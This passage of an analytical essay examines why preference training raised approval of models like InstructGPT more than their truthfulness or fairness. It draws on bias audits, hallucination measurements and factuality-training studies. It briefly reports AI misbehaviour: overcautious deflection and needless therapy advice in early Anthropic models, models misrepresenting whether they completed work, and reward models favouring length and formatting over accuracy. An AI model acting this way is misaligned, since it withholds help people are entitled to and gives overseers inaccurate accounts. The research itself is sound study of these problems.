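Two answers from the same model are often both true or both false, and most of the answers that OpenAI's raters compared came from its supervised models. If a model answers a question truthfully with probability q, the probability that one of two independent answers is true and the other false is 2q(1 − q). This is 50% for a question the model gets right half the time, but only 4% for a misconception it repeats 98% of the time. Ranking more answers at once helps, since the chance that at least one of nine answers avoids the misconception is 17%. The ratings still carry the least information about truth on the questions that the model most consistently gets wrong.

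Learning about a rare property also does little to improve a reward model's predictions of its raters' choices. Suppose that raters choose the better answer 60% of the time when two otherwise equal answers differ in some property. A reward model that has learned the property predicts those choices correctly 60% of the time instead of 50%. If 20% of pairs differ in truthfulness, learning about truthfulness raises overall accuracy by 2 points. If 0.5% differ in fairness, learning about fairness raises it by 0.05 points. OpenAI reported the accuracy of its reward models with a margin of ±0.4 points, so readers could not tell from that figure whether the models had learned anything about fairness.

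Learning from rare examples is harder but still possible. In this example, 0.5% of OpenAI's 33,000 prompts would be 165 prompts, and a network trained on much of the web may need few examples to recognize a slur. But reinforcement learning used the same mix of prompts, so even a reward model that penalized unfairness correctly would rarely have had an unfair answer to penalize.

Both developers also discarded the closest comparisons. OpenAI dropped ties, and Anthropic kept a comparison only if the rater expressed more than the weakest preference. Comparisons between answers that differ by one small inaccuracy are likely to be among those discarded. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, warns that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the data may teach a preference for a certain format but not subtle truthfulness. *Preference learning in shades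 of gray* (2026) adds that a single choice compresses many judgments into one, so a reward model may pick up superficial patterns such as length or politeness.

Studies of later reward models have found such patterns. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and language models used as judges on pairs of answers that differed in one stylistic feature. The models preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the more verbose one 60.1% of the time. The study also looked for the origin of these biases in the training comparisons. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) found that in Anthropic's preference data, the two features that most increased an answer's predicted score were educational content and a clear division into sections, which false answers can have as well as true ones.

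### Truthfulness after training on general preferences

If general preference data do not target truthfulness, training on them should not reliably improve it. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) tested this on four open models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, using about 100,000 of Anthropic's comparisons. They first used supervised fine-tuning to train each model on the answers raters had chosen. They then trained one copy with proximal policy optimization, as OpenAI had done, and another with direct preference optimization, and evaluated each model at every stage.

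| Property | Change after the full training | Stage mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA, multiple choice) | Accuracy down 25% on average | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Agreement with stereotypes | From under 0.4 to over 0.8 | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Toxicity | Negligible | Small rise, then small fall |
| Failure to recognize wrong actions | From 56.8% to about 39% | Both stages |
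| Leaks of private information | Up 12% | Preference training |

The 25% appears to be a relative change, such as a fall from 40% to 30%, because the paper describes the drop from 56.8% to about 39% as a 31% improvement. The paper calls the loss of truthfulness slight in one of its captions.

It matters which training stage did the damage, because a rater's choice shows only that one answer is better than another, while supervised fine-tuning trains the model to copy the chosen answer, mistakes included. Li and colleagues found that 5.7% of the chosen answers were highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. Copying the chosen answers made the models slightly more toxic, and learning from the comparisons then made them less toxic.

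A language model wrote the example answers that Li and colleagues used, but OpenAI's contractors wrote the ones for InstructGPT. The result from Li and colleagues therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's supervised fine-tuning was harmful. On OpenAI's automatic measure, that fine-tuning only slightly changed the share of true and informative answers.

The truthfulness result also conflicts with that of Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained on the same body of comparisons and found that larger models improved on multiple-choice TruthfulQA. They did not fine-tune on the chosen answers first, and their largest model had 52 billion parameters. They also found that models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters tended to get worse at standard tests after preference training. Li and colleagues expect larger models to behave like theirs, but Anthropic's results give reason to doubt this.

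The scoring may have added to the loss. The models had to repeat the correct option in full, and the published check of whether they followed this format covers only the models before training. In the paper's only sample answer, the model gives the correct option's number followed by a wrong option's text.

The bias result has a more serious weakness. Li and colleagues showed the models 1,152 stereotyped statements about 24 groups and asked whether they agreed, so "yes" was always the biased answer. The ethics test described 983 wrong actions and asked whether each was wrong, so "yes" was always correct. A model that said "yes" more often would look both more ethical and more prejudiced, which is the pattern they found. They offer a similar explanation, suggesting that the helpfulness data made the models more inclined to agree with users. Either way, the bias test gives little evidence of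 whether the models became more likely to bring up stereotypes themselves.

Despite these problems, the results modestly support the training-target account. General preference data did not make these small models more truthful or less biased, but the models did improve at recognizing wrong actions, the property that Li and colleagues considered closest to the purpose of Anthropic's data. The researchers also estimated how much each training example contributed to each change. In some cases, a few examples accounted for most of the change, including one of the larger models' loss of truthfulness during fine-tuning. The researchers propose removing such harmful examples, but they did not retrain a model without them.

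### Instructions that did mention truth

Both developers asked for truthfulness, which is the most direct objection to this account. OpenAI told its raters to put helpfulness first but also to consider truthfulness and biased or toxic language. Anthropic told its raters that "lying isn't helpful". Bai and colleagues think this instruction presumably explains their assistant's gain on TruthfulQA, although they did not expect raters to do much fact-checking. The defensible claim is therefore that truthfulness was a secondary aim of early training, with few prompts to teach it.

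OpenAI's choice of raters is another difficulty for this account. The company screened applicants on how well they flagged toxic or otherwise sensitive text, how closely their rankings matched the researchers', and how they answered sensitive prompts. No part of the test specifically measured how well they caught false claims. If results followed aims, toxicity and bias should have improved more than truthfulness, but the reverse happened. The only explanation consistent with this account is that the prompts gave raters very little prejudice to spot, even though they were good at spotting it.

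There is some evidence that instructions to raters shape a model's behavior. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that the result could not be predicted accurately, and listed factors such as the cannonball's density and the distance to the pumpkin. Ouyang and colleagues observe that the pumpkin would probably explode. They suspect that the model hedged partly because OpenAI had told raters to reward epistemic humility, so raters favored answers that hedged and the reward model learned to do the same.

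If they are right, one line in the instructions changed how the model answered simple questions. It may even have outweighed a tendency to favor assertive writing, since the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiments, who had no such instruction, gave higher scores to more assertive texts. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) offers a reason to expect instructions to have this much influence. In two collections of ratings, it identifies judgments that people seem to have made up on the spot from whichever criteria were salient, and an instruction can make a criterion salient.

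The pumpkin example also shows how an instruction can fail. OpenAI wanted the model to admit uncertainty when it was uncertain, but the model hedged on a question with a fairly clear answer. Raters can easily see a hedge, but they need to know the answer to judge whether it is warranted. Telling raters to put truthfulness first might likewise have produced answers that look more careful without being more accurate. The example therefore supports the claim that models learn what developers ask raters to reward, but only for qualities that raters can recognize. OpenAI did not test its suspicion, and Ouyang and colleagues call for more study of how different instructions affect the ratings and the resulting model.

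### What the 85% win rate measured

Because the priorities were reversed, the raters who preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time were supposed to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. This makes the gap between approval and truthfulness harder to understand at first, since their preference might suggest that InstructGPT had become much more truthful.

The mix of prompts makes that conclusion unsafe. Open questions, closed questions, summaries and requests to extract information made up 21% of the reward model's prompts. Suppose the test prompts had the same mix, truth mattered only on these types, and InstructGPT was no more truthful than GPT-3 and won half of the prompts of these types. It would then win 85% overall if it won 94% of the remaining prompts. It would match its 71% win rate against GPT-3 with worked examples if it won 77% of them. Both rates are plausible for a model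 that follows instructions much better.

By the same arithmetic, InstructGPT must have won at least 29% of the factual prompts to reach 85% overall, even if it won every other prompt. This lower limit is weak, but it means raters can't have found InstructGPT less truthful than GPT-3 on nearly all of those factual prompts.

OpenAI's evaluation instructions also gave priority to helpfulness in some cases. Raters were to prefer an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless it concerned a high-stakes matter such as medical advice. GPT-3 often failed to attempt the task, so this exception could have applied to many comparisons.

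The win rate is also a problem for the training-target account. If helpfulness and truthfulness had often conflicted on customers' prompts, a model trained to put helpfulness first should have lost many comparisons judged by raters who put truthfulness first, but it lost few. The conflicts may have been rare, in which case the order of priorities in training can't have reduced truthfulness much, and the shortage of suitable prompts is the better explanation. Or they may have been common and raters did not notice them, as the rating account would predict.

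A third possibility is that GPT-3 was too weak a baseline to show what OpenAI gave up by putting helpfulness first. InstructGPT followed instructions better and made up less, so raters could prefer it whether they put helpfulness or truthfulness first. Measuring the tradeoff would require comparing InstructGPT with a model trained on the same prompts by raters who put truthfulness first, and OpenAI reported no such model.

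## What measurements closer to real use show

If the strong form of the benchmark account is right and OpenAI's tests missed a real improvement, measurements that resemble ordinary use should show gains in truthfulness and fairness that the tests did not. The clearest test would be to measure GPT-3 and InstructGPT themselves this way, but hardly anyone did. Most realistic measurements cover later models, which developers also trained differently.

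### An audit from 2022

DisinfoLab, a student-led think tank at the College of William & Mary, compared GPT-3 and InstructGPT within weeks of InstructGPT's release. It collected 1,645 completions of text about racial, religious, gender and sexual-orientation groups, and classified each as positive, neutral or negative. Its members reported in Diplomatic Courier in March 2022 that 43.83% of GPT-3's completions were negative, compared with 38.36% of InstructGPT's.

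If each model wrote 1,645 independent completions, chance alone would rarely produce a drop that large. But the improvement is small, at 0.23 on the log-odds scale compared with 1.73 for InstructGPT's 85% win rate. All of it came from completions about religion and about race, ethnicity and nationality, while those about gender and sexual orientation became slightly worse.

The audit is weak evidence even for this small gain. DisinfoLab was interested in search engines, so it tested autocompletion, which is not how most customers used InstructGPT. It also counted negative text without comparing groups, so a model that wrote more positively about everyone would look less biased.

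### The same request under different names

In a later OpenAI study, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) tested whether ChatGPT answers people differently depending on their names, which it can store between conversations. They took the first messages of real chats and had the model answer them again for users with names typical of women or of men, and for users with names associated with four racial groups. The data included 1.1 million requests covering 66 common tasks, such as writing a story or giving career advice.

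GPT-4o then judged pairs of answers without knowing which name had received which. It decided whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the opposite assignment would be, or neither. The score for a request x is

h(x) = P(stereotyped pair) − P(reversed pair).

The subtraction removes differences that arise by chance. One user asked for simple projects for "ece", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If women and men each get education projects half the time, 25% of pairs fit the stereotype and 25% reverse it, so the score is zero. If women get education projects half the time and men only 5% of the time, the score is 0.5 × 0.95 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.45. The method can therefore detect a harm that appears only across many responses, which no single user would notice.

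In a random sample of chats, all six models tested scored below 0.1%. Scores were highest on open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, scored above 2% when asked for stories, while the others stayed below 1% on every task. For GPT-4o mini, stereotyped pairs were about ten times as common as reversed ones. Human ratings agreed closely with GPT-4o's on gender, with a correlation of 0.86, but the correlations for race were between 0.34 and 0.75, which makes the race results less reliable.

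The researchers also compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, on 19 sets of requests chosen partly because they had shown bias. After training, the models' bias scores were between 8% and 37% of their earlier level. The figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the closest of the four to InstructGPT, was 31%. This is the best evidence for the strong form of the benchmark account, because a measure based on real requests showed a large improvement of a kind that OpenAI's 2022 tests had not.

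However, the comparison started from each model after supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether the finished model was fairer than one trained only on internet text. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning made small models agree with stereotypes more often, and later training might only reverse such an increase. Eloundou and colleagues also note that other measures taken after fine-tuning may have contributed to the improvement.

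A more basic limit is that the score measures only differences caused by the user's name. A model that makes the mechanic a man in every story, whatever the user's name, scores zero. Reinforcement learning tends to make answers less varied, which could lower the score without making the content less stereotyped.

Sometimes the score falls simply because the model gets better at the task. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o mini answered the prompt "What is 44:4" with a ratio of adults to infants for a user named Melissa, and with chromosomes and genetic algorithms for a user named Anthony. After reinforcement learning, it gave both users the same answer, that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

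Models of the same generation still did badly on a static test. *Quantifying ChatGPT's gender bias* reports results on WinoBias, the pronoun test that DeepMind had used on Sparrow. GPT-3.5 got 34% of the questions wrong when the correct answer went against a gender stereotype, and 12% when it fitted one. For GPT-4 the figures were 26% and 8%. According to the analysis, a benchmark can't measure how often people encounter such bias in real use. WinoBias consists entirely of sentences that invite a stereotype, whereas many ChatGPT requests give the model no opportunity to express one.

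### Ten bias tests on the same ten models

The two kinds of test could give different results because one is faulty or because they measure different things. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* by running ten bias tests on ten recent models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.2. The tests contained 268 items about 40 occupations. Some tests used direct questions, while others had the model describe a person, draft a reference letter or choose between two equally qualified job candidates.

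Eight of the ten tests detected gender bias. The other two, BBQ and BiasAsker, use questions about stereotypes that are so direct that the models nearly always gave a neutral answer. Yet the same models scored 0.57 on Marked Personas, which measures stereotypes in free descriptions of people and where 0 means no bias. The strong form of the benchmark account is true only if the well-known benchmarks missed an improvement, but here they missed remaining bias.

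The tests did not agree on which models were most biased. Guey and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W. If m tests each rank n models, and R_i is the sum of the ranks that model i receives, then

W = 12 · Σ (R_i − R̄)² / ( m² (n³ − n) ),

where R̄ is the average of these sums. W is 1 if every test gives the same order. Random rankings give 1/m on average, which is about 0.12 for the eight tests that detected bias. The actual value was 0.07, and it would have had to exceed 0.23 to be statistically significant. It covers nine models, because Claude Sonnet 4 refused to choose between job candidates. With so few models, the result rules out strong agreement but not weak agreement.

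The tests may rank the models differently because the models are so similar that random error decides their order. If so, rankings from two halves of the same test should also differ. The researchers split each test's items in half and compared the two rankings. Only two tests scored above 0.5 on this measure of reliability, where 1 is perfect. Another possible reason is that the tests measure different properties.

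The researchers added six older or smaller models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, to distinguish between these explanations. Larger real differences between models should make each test more consistent with itself. They should also make the tests agree more with each other, but only if the tests measure the same property.

Reliability rose from 0.39 to 0.71 for Marked Personas, from 0.11 to 0.22 for BiasLab (which asks models to agree or disagree with mirrored statements), and from 0.04 to 0.13 for a survey of workplace opinions. Agreement between tests stayed at the level of chance, with W at 0.13 for all sixteen models and 0.11 for the six weaker ones. The weaker group scored as more biased on only two of the six tests in this comparison. Guey and colleagues conclude that the tests probably measure different things.

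The control is less decisive than it seems because most of the tests remained unreliable. Random error limits the correlation between two tests to the square root of the product of their reliabilities. That limit is √(0.71 × 0.22), or 0.40, for Marked Personas and BiasLab, and 0.17 for BiasLab and the opinion survey. Even tests of exactly the same property would therefore have agreed only weakly. The control also did not include the two most reliable tests.

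The direction of the bias is better evidence, because it changed with the format of the test, and random error would not produce that pattern. When forced to choose between equal candidates, the models favored women, with a score of −0.37. When they wrote descriptions or worked out whom a pronoun referred to, they followed male stereotypes, with scores of 0.57 and 0.27. The split was similar for social class. The models chose the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 hiring decisions, but their descriptions of people leaned mildly toward class stereotypes.

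The split did not hold for age. Guey and colleagues had designed both of the tests that favored women, and had rebuilt the others from published descriptions instead of running the original code. Still, other researchers have found a similar mismatch within a single benchmark, BBQ. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that bias in five models' written reasoning was, in most cases, at most moderately correlated with bias in their answers.

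If bias consists of several properties, a decrease in one does not show that the old tests were wrong about another. For example, ChatGPT may treat users named Melissa and Anthony more equally while still portraying mechanics as male when it writes for either of them.

### Bias when nobody mentions race

Several studies have found that preference training changes what a model says about a group when a prompt names it, but not how the model responds to indirect signs of group membership. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. The researchers showed the models tweets in African American English or standard American English, and measured how strongly each model associated the writer with adjectives such as "intelligent" or "lazy". These prompts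 never mentioned race, but in a separate test the researchers asked about African Americans openly.

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) similarly compared the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 before and after post-training, the stages that follow training on general text. In the open test, they asked the model how much it agreed that "black" is related to a word such as "revolver". In the indirect test, they had it match "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". An unbiased model would link "black" with the negative word half the time.

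| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues: favorability of adjectives, race named (−2 to 2) | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Hofmann and colleagues: favorability of adjectives, dialect only (−2 to 2) | −1.15 | −1.03 |
| Sun and colleagues: agreement with stated stereotypes (ideal 0%) | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Sun and colleagues: stereotyped word associations (ideal 50%) | 64.1% | 91.4% |

The small improvement for dialect was not statistically significant. With only nine prompts per model, the figures are compatible with a true change anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.55. Even the top of that range is well below the 0.83 gain when the prompt named the group. GPT-3.5 was a later model that differed from GPT-3 in more than the use of human ratings, so the comparison can't isolate their effect.

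Dialect also influenced decisions. In imaginary trials, the models tested convicted 68.7% of defendants when their only statement was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. Nobody should use a language model this way, but the result shows that the associations can affect verdicts as well as the choice of adjectives.

Hofmann and colleagues point out that common preference datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. That supports the training-target account. The rating account also fits, because raters do not see matched messages in the two dialects.

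The rise in negative word associations that Sun and colleagues found is harder to interpret, because "black" is also a color. When their prompts made clear that the words were colors, the trained model made the negative link 93.6% of the time, almost the same as before. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the figure dropped to 38.5%, below an even split. The model may have learned to connect the color black, rather than Black people, with guilt and weapons.

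Sun and colleagues think instead that the model does not represent the words as possibly referring to race, so whatever it has learned about avoiding racism has no effect. When they altered a smaller Llama model's internal activity so that it represented the words as racial terms, its stereotyped associations fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. This shows that representing the words as racial reduces the effect, but not that the original associations were about Black people.

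These results help reconcile the studies of names and dialect. Sun and colleagues' trained model showed no stereotyped bias when names signaled race, and the models in the ChatGPT study came to treat women's and men's names more evenly. Training against open prejudice may work when the cue is as clear as a name but not when it is as subtle as a dialect. In ordinary use, dialect matters more for many people because it appears in every message they write, while their race usually goes unmentioned.

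### False claims in real conversations

Researchers have measured factual errors in real conversations more often than bias, though again mostly in later models. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) uses the data closest to 2022. It examines 800 answers from people's conversations with various chatbots between April and August 2023, leaving out stories and computer code. Of these answers, 31.4% contained a hallucination, defined as content that is incorrect or inconsistent with the user's input or the conversation. In 157 answers, about 20% of the total, the hallucination conflicted with known facts.

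Three trained annotators labeled half of the conversations, and their agreement was only 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If people looking for errors disagree this often, raters choosing the better of two answers will miss many errors, which would support the rating account.

Newer models make fewer errors. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows error rates for answers to real ChatGPT requests. The table pairs each model with the successor named in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*.

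| Older and newer model | Answers with a major false claim | Share of claims that were false | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, then gpt-5-thinking | 22.0% to 4.8% | 12.7% to 4.5% | 7.7 to 7.2 |
| GPT-4o, then gpt-5-main | 20.6% to 11.6% | 12.9% to 9.6% | 6.8 to 5.9 |

The last column shows whether a model avoided false claims merely by saying less. The newer models made somewhat fewer correct claims, but the drop is too small to explain the improvement in gpt-5-thinking.

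Error rates on static tests are very different from those measured in conditions closer to real use. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, two versions of GPT-5 answered falsely 49% and 52% of the time, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. These questions are deliberately difficult, while many everyday requests are easy, and a model with web access can look up the facts.

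SimpleQA also shows how a scoring rule can hide a gain. In OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini have similar accuracy, but o4-mini gives a wrong answer 75% of the time and the newer model only 26%. The newer model declines to answer about half of the questions, which doesn't improve its place in a ranking by accuracy. The benchmark account predicts missed improvements like this one. Uncredited refusals can't explain InstructGPT's TruthfulQA score, though, because TruthfulQA counts a refusal as true.

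Realistic conditions can also reveal more errors. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) reports more hallucinations in conversations with real users than with simulated ones, because the real users asked for details such as a specific weather forecast or web link. But these users marked the errors in their own conversations, while other people marked those in the simulated ones, so part of the difference may come from who was checking.

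Errors remain common even when the model has a source to work from, as in the closed-domain tasks where InstructGPT made up information less often than GPT-3. *K-FinHallu* (2026) describes a field test of a Korean financial chatbot that looks up documents before answering. Reviewers flagged 960 of 2,265 answers as faulty in some way. Experts inspected 434 of these and confirmed hallucinations in 224, which gives an estimated hallucination rate of (960 / 2,265) × (224 / 434), or 21.9%, across all answers. This estimate assumes that the unflagged answers contained no hallucinations.

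*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) found hallucinations in 12 of 40 answers about a collection of documents. ChatGPT hallucinated in 6 of 15 answers, and Google's NotebookLM, which cites passages from the documents, in 2 of 15. Only NotebookLM's rate, 13%, was lower than InstructGPT's 21%, but the sample is small, and the tasks and definitions differ too much for the comparison to show a lack of progress.

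By the release of GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on past conversations in which users had reported a factual error. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that the strongest version made slightly fewer errors in these conversations than GPT-5.5 and was significantly less likely to repeat the error the user had reported. These conversations are harder than average, so the results don't give an overall error rate.

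OpenAI also had the new model write the last reply in ordinary past conversations and checked the replies for signs of dishonesty. Compared with GPT-5.5, the new model misrepresented whether it had completed its work about 30% less often and concealed its uncertainty 10% less often. This test comes closer to measuring honesty than a count of false claims does, although an automated judge decided which replies showed these behaviors.

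### How far the gap closes

For truthfulness, realistic measurements make the gap with human approval look smaller. In 2022 the only such measurement was the fall in invented content on customers' closed-domain tasks, which was larger than the gain that human judges found on TruthfulQA. The later figures show that truthfulness in real use can improve a great deal. From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, answers with a major false claim fell by 1.72 on the log-odds scale, almost the same as the log-odds of InstructGPT's 85% win rate. But o3 had already been through reinforcement learning, so the drop reflects progress between two generations of trained models, not the effect of first training a model on human ratings.

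Whether fairness gained less than approval depends on the kind of bias. Name-based stereotypes in GPT-3.5 Turbo fell to 31% of their earlier level, a change of roughly 1.2 on the same scale. The fairest comparison is InstructGPT's 73% win rate over a model with only supervised fine-tuning, which is 1.0. Although these figures come from different models, they suggest that the gap could disappear for this kind of bias. The gap remains for dialect bias, because favorability barely changed while approval rose. Sun and colleagues' word associations would show a loss in fairness rather than a gain if they reflect race, but they may only reflect color.

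These results don't settle what happened in 2022, because OpenAI changed its training as well as its measurements. For GPT-5, it scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward, according to a passage of the system card quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. If a later model does well on a realistic measure, the old tests may have missed a similar gain in InstructGPT, which would fit the benchmark account. But the later model's developer may also have started training for the property in the meantime, which would fit the training-target account.

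## What happened when developers trained for truthfulness and fairness directly

Later work can test the training-target account. If truthfulness and fairness lagged behind approval because OpenAI and Anthropic mostly trained for helpfulness, both should improve once developers train for them, even with ordinary raters. Under the rating account, they should improve only if the new feedback catches the falsehood and unfairness that raters used to miss.

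### Harmlessness at Anthropic

Bai and colleagues collected Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness data from similar crowdworkers with nearly the same interface, so the harmlessness data come close to a natural experiment. For the harmlessness data, crowdworkers tried to make the model misbehave and chose the more harmful of two answers, which training then treated as the worse one.

The researchers also trained reward models on different mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Each mixture contained 42,000 comparisons, and the share from the harmlessness task ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of 10%. The reward model trained only on helpfulness did worse than chance on the harmlessness choices, so the helpfulness comparisons must have led it to score harmful answers higher. Reward models trained only on harmlessness failed at helpfulness in the same way, but large models trained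 on a mixture did well at both.

Anthropic did not select crowdworkers for the quality of their choices, and its researchers agreed with them only about 63% of the time. Training on the crowdworkers' choices still made the assistant much harder to provoke into harmful responses, so imperfect raters were good enough once Anthropic asked them about harm.

However, the prompts changed along with the question. Conversations in the harmlessness task were full of harmful requests, so the new prompts may have mattered as much as the new question. This is a minor problem for the training-target account, which already includes a shortage of suitable prompts as a cause, alongside the developers' priorities. A bigger problem is that the rating account predicts the same success, because someone trying to provoke an insult or a robbery plan can easily tell when it has worked. Training for a property directly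 is also not always enough. Sparrow kept breaking its stereotype rule even though the rule gave raters a specific target, but DeepMind had few ratings for that rule.

Anthropic's early models also overdid harmlessness. Some recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Refusing or deflecting is an easy way to avoid harm, and raters who always picked the more harmful answer never showed the model what a good reply to a harmful request looks like.

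### Raters who mark false sentences

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) provides a closer test for truthfulness because it kept the raters and the task the same and changed only what the raters reported. The model, T5-large, has less than a billion parameters and answered questions using passages that contained the relevant facts. For one set of ratings, workers compared whole answers. For the other, the same group of workers marked irrelevant parts, false or unverifiable statements, and missing information. Both kinds of rating took about six minutes per question.

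Wu and colleagues trained one model on the comparisons and another on three separate rewards for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness.

| Model | Sentences without factual errors | Parts without irrelevance or repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 74.9% | 51.3% |
| Then trained on overall comparisons | 78.1% | 48.2% |
| Then trained on marked errors | 81.6% | 51.3% |

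These figures come from the reward models that Wu and colleagues used in training, so they could overstate the gains. But workers who checked 200 of the answers ranked the three models in the same order for factual errors.

The result partly supports both accounts. Overall comparisons produced almost half of the reduction in false sentences (3.2 of 6.7 points), so ordinary preferences carry information about truth when raters have a source to check. Asking raters directly about errors then doubled the gain, without better raters.

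Training for other good qualities can make a model less truthful than it was before. On a separate set of questions, 73.5% of the model's sentences were free of factual errors at the start, and 82.5% were after training with all three rewards. When the researchers removed the factual reward and trained only for relevance and completeness, the figure fell to 64.0%. The model had learned to answer directly without using the passages, and it made up much of what it wrote.

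The comparison between the two kinds of rating is flawed because the model trained on marked errors also got feedback more often, after every sentence or part of a sentence instead of once per answer. This may explain some of its gain in factual accuracy. Wu and colleagues showed in a toxicity experiment that more frequent feedback helps by itself. They trained GPT-2 to lower its score on the Perspective API, the classifier OpenAI had used to test InstructGPT. The average worst score among four continuations fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with one reward per text, and to 0.081 with a reward after each sentence.

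The toxicity experiment also supports the training-target account. InstructGPT became less toxic only when the prompt asked for respect, while GPT-2 became less toxic without that instruction when training penalized toxicity. However, the experiment used the same classifier to reward GPT-2 during training and to score its toxicity afterward.

### Automatic fact-checking

Human fact-checking is expensive. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that a professional needs nine minutes to check one generated biography. The researchers used software instead. A Llama model wrote several answers to each prompt, GPT-3.5 split the answers into individual claims, and a smaller model checked each claim against Wikipedia. In each pair of answers, the one with the higher share of supported claims was labeled as preferred, and the researchers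 trained the Llama model on these pairs with direct preference optimization. The biographies of 296 people yielded at most 13,320 pairs, while Anthropic had collected more than 160,000 comparisons.

A second version used no reference text. The software turned each claim into a question, had a Llama model answer it 20 times, and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Responses whose claims had higher average confidence counted as preferred.

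| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | False claims, biographies | Correct claims per biography | False claims, medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat (ordinary RLHF) | 25.2% | 19.0 | 36.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 29.9% | 12.2 | 36.5% |
| Trained on Wikipedia checks | 10.5% | 17.1 | 21.7% |
| Trained on model confidence | 15.4% | 11.3 | 29.6% |

The model trained on Wikipedia checks had an error rate 58% lower than Llama 2 Chat's on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions. People who checked the older Llama 1's biographies against Wikipedia confirmed a large gain, from 58% of facts correct with supervised fine-tuning alone to 85% after factual training.

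However, Llama 2 Chat is a general assistant, while the researchers trained the other models only for these two kinds of text. A fairer comparison is between Llama 2 Chat before and after the same factual training, which lowered its error rate from 25% to 17% on biographies and from 36% to 32% on medical questions. These gains are smaller but still clear, and the model had already been through ordinary preference training.

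Factual training also changed the model's style. GPT-4 judged the factuality-trained Llama 2 less conversational than the supervised model in 66% of 32 samples. Raters who like a conversational tone might therefore approve less of the more truthful model, although Tian and colleagues did not measure approval.

### Rewards for admitting ignorance

A model can also avoid a false answer by admitting that it does not know, but many training methods discourage this. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two rewards that differ only in how they score such an admission. Both gave +1 for an answer that an automatic checker judged correct and −1 for a false one. For an admission of ignorance, the two-level reward gave −1 and the three-level reward gave 0.

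Both rewards give +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so if the model would be right with probability p, its average reward for answering is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. The two-level reward also gives −1 when the model admits it doesn't know, so guessing is better whenever it has any chance of being right. The three-level reward gives 0 for admitting it doesn't know, so guessing is better only if p is above 50%.

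Wei and colleagues used a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same question and favors those with above-average rewards. If a model produces one false answer and one "I don't know", the two-level reward scores both at −1, so the model learns nothing from the difference, while the three-level reward scores "I don't know" higher.

They trained models on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. The table gives results on CRAG's test questions for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which received retrieved documents along with each question.

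| Training | Correct | False | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| RLHF | 52.7% | 39.7% | 7.6% |
| Two-level reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-level reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

False answers fell by 24 points with the three-level reward. About a third of that drop came from more correct answers and the rest from declining to answer. The model declined selectively, turning down 84.5% of the difficult questions that almost no method answered correctly, while some of the other trained models gave false answers to nearly all of them. Its rate of false answers on CRAG was between 18.2% and 20.2% across three judge models, so the result does not depend on a single judge.

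The three-level reward also reduced false answers on three other sets of factual questions, on which the model had not been trained. Across all four sets, it lowered the average rate of false answers from 54.1% to 18.8%, while RLHF lowered it to 49.6%. When the model answered without retrieved documents, the three-level reward lowered the average from 53.1% to 20.5%, while RLHF raised it to 57.8%.

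The reward for admitting ignorance determines how confident a model should be before it answers. If that reward is a, the model should answer only when p, its chance of being right, is above (1 + a) / 2. Wei and colleagues set a to −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which gives thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. The resulting rates of false answers were 26.9%, 19.4% and 15.8%. Correct answers also fell, from 57.7% to 56.6% and then 50.5%, because a more cautious model withholds some answers that would have been right.

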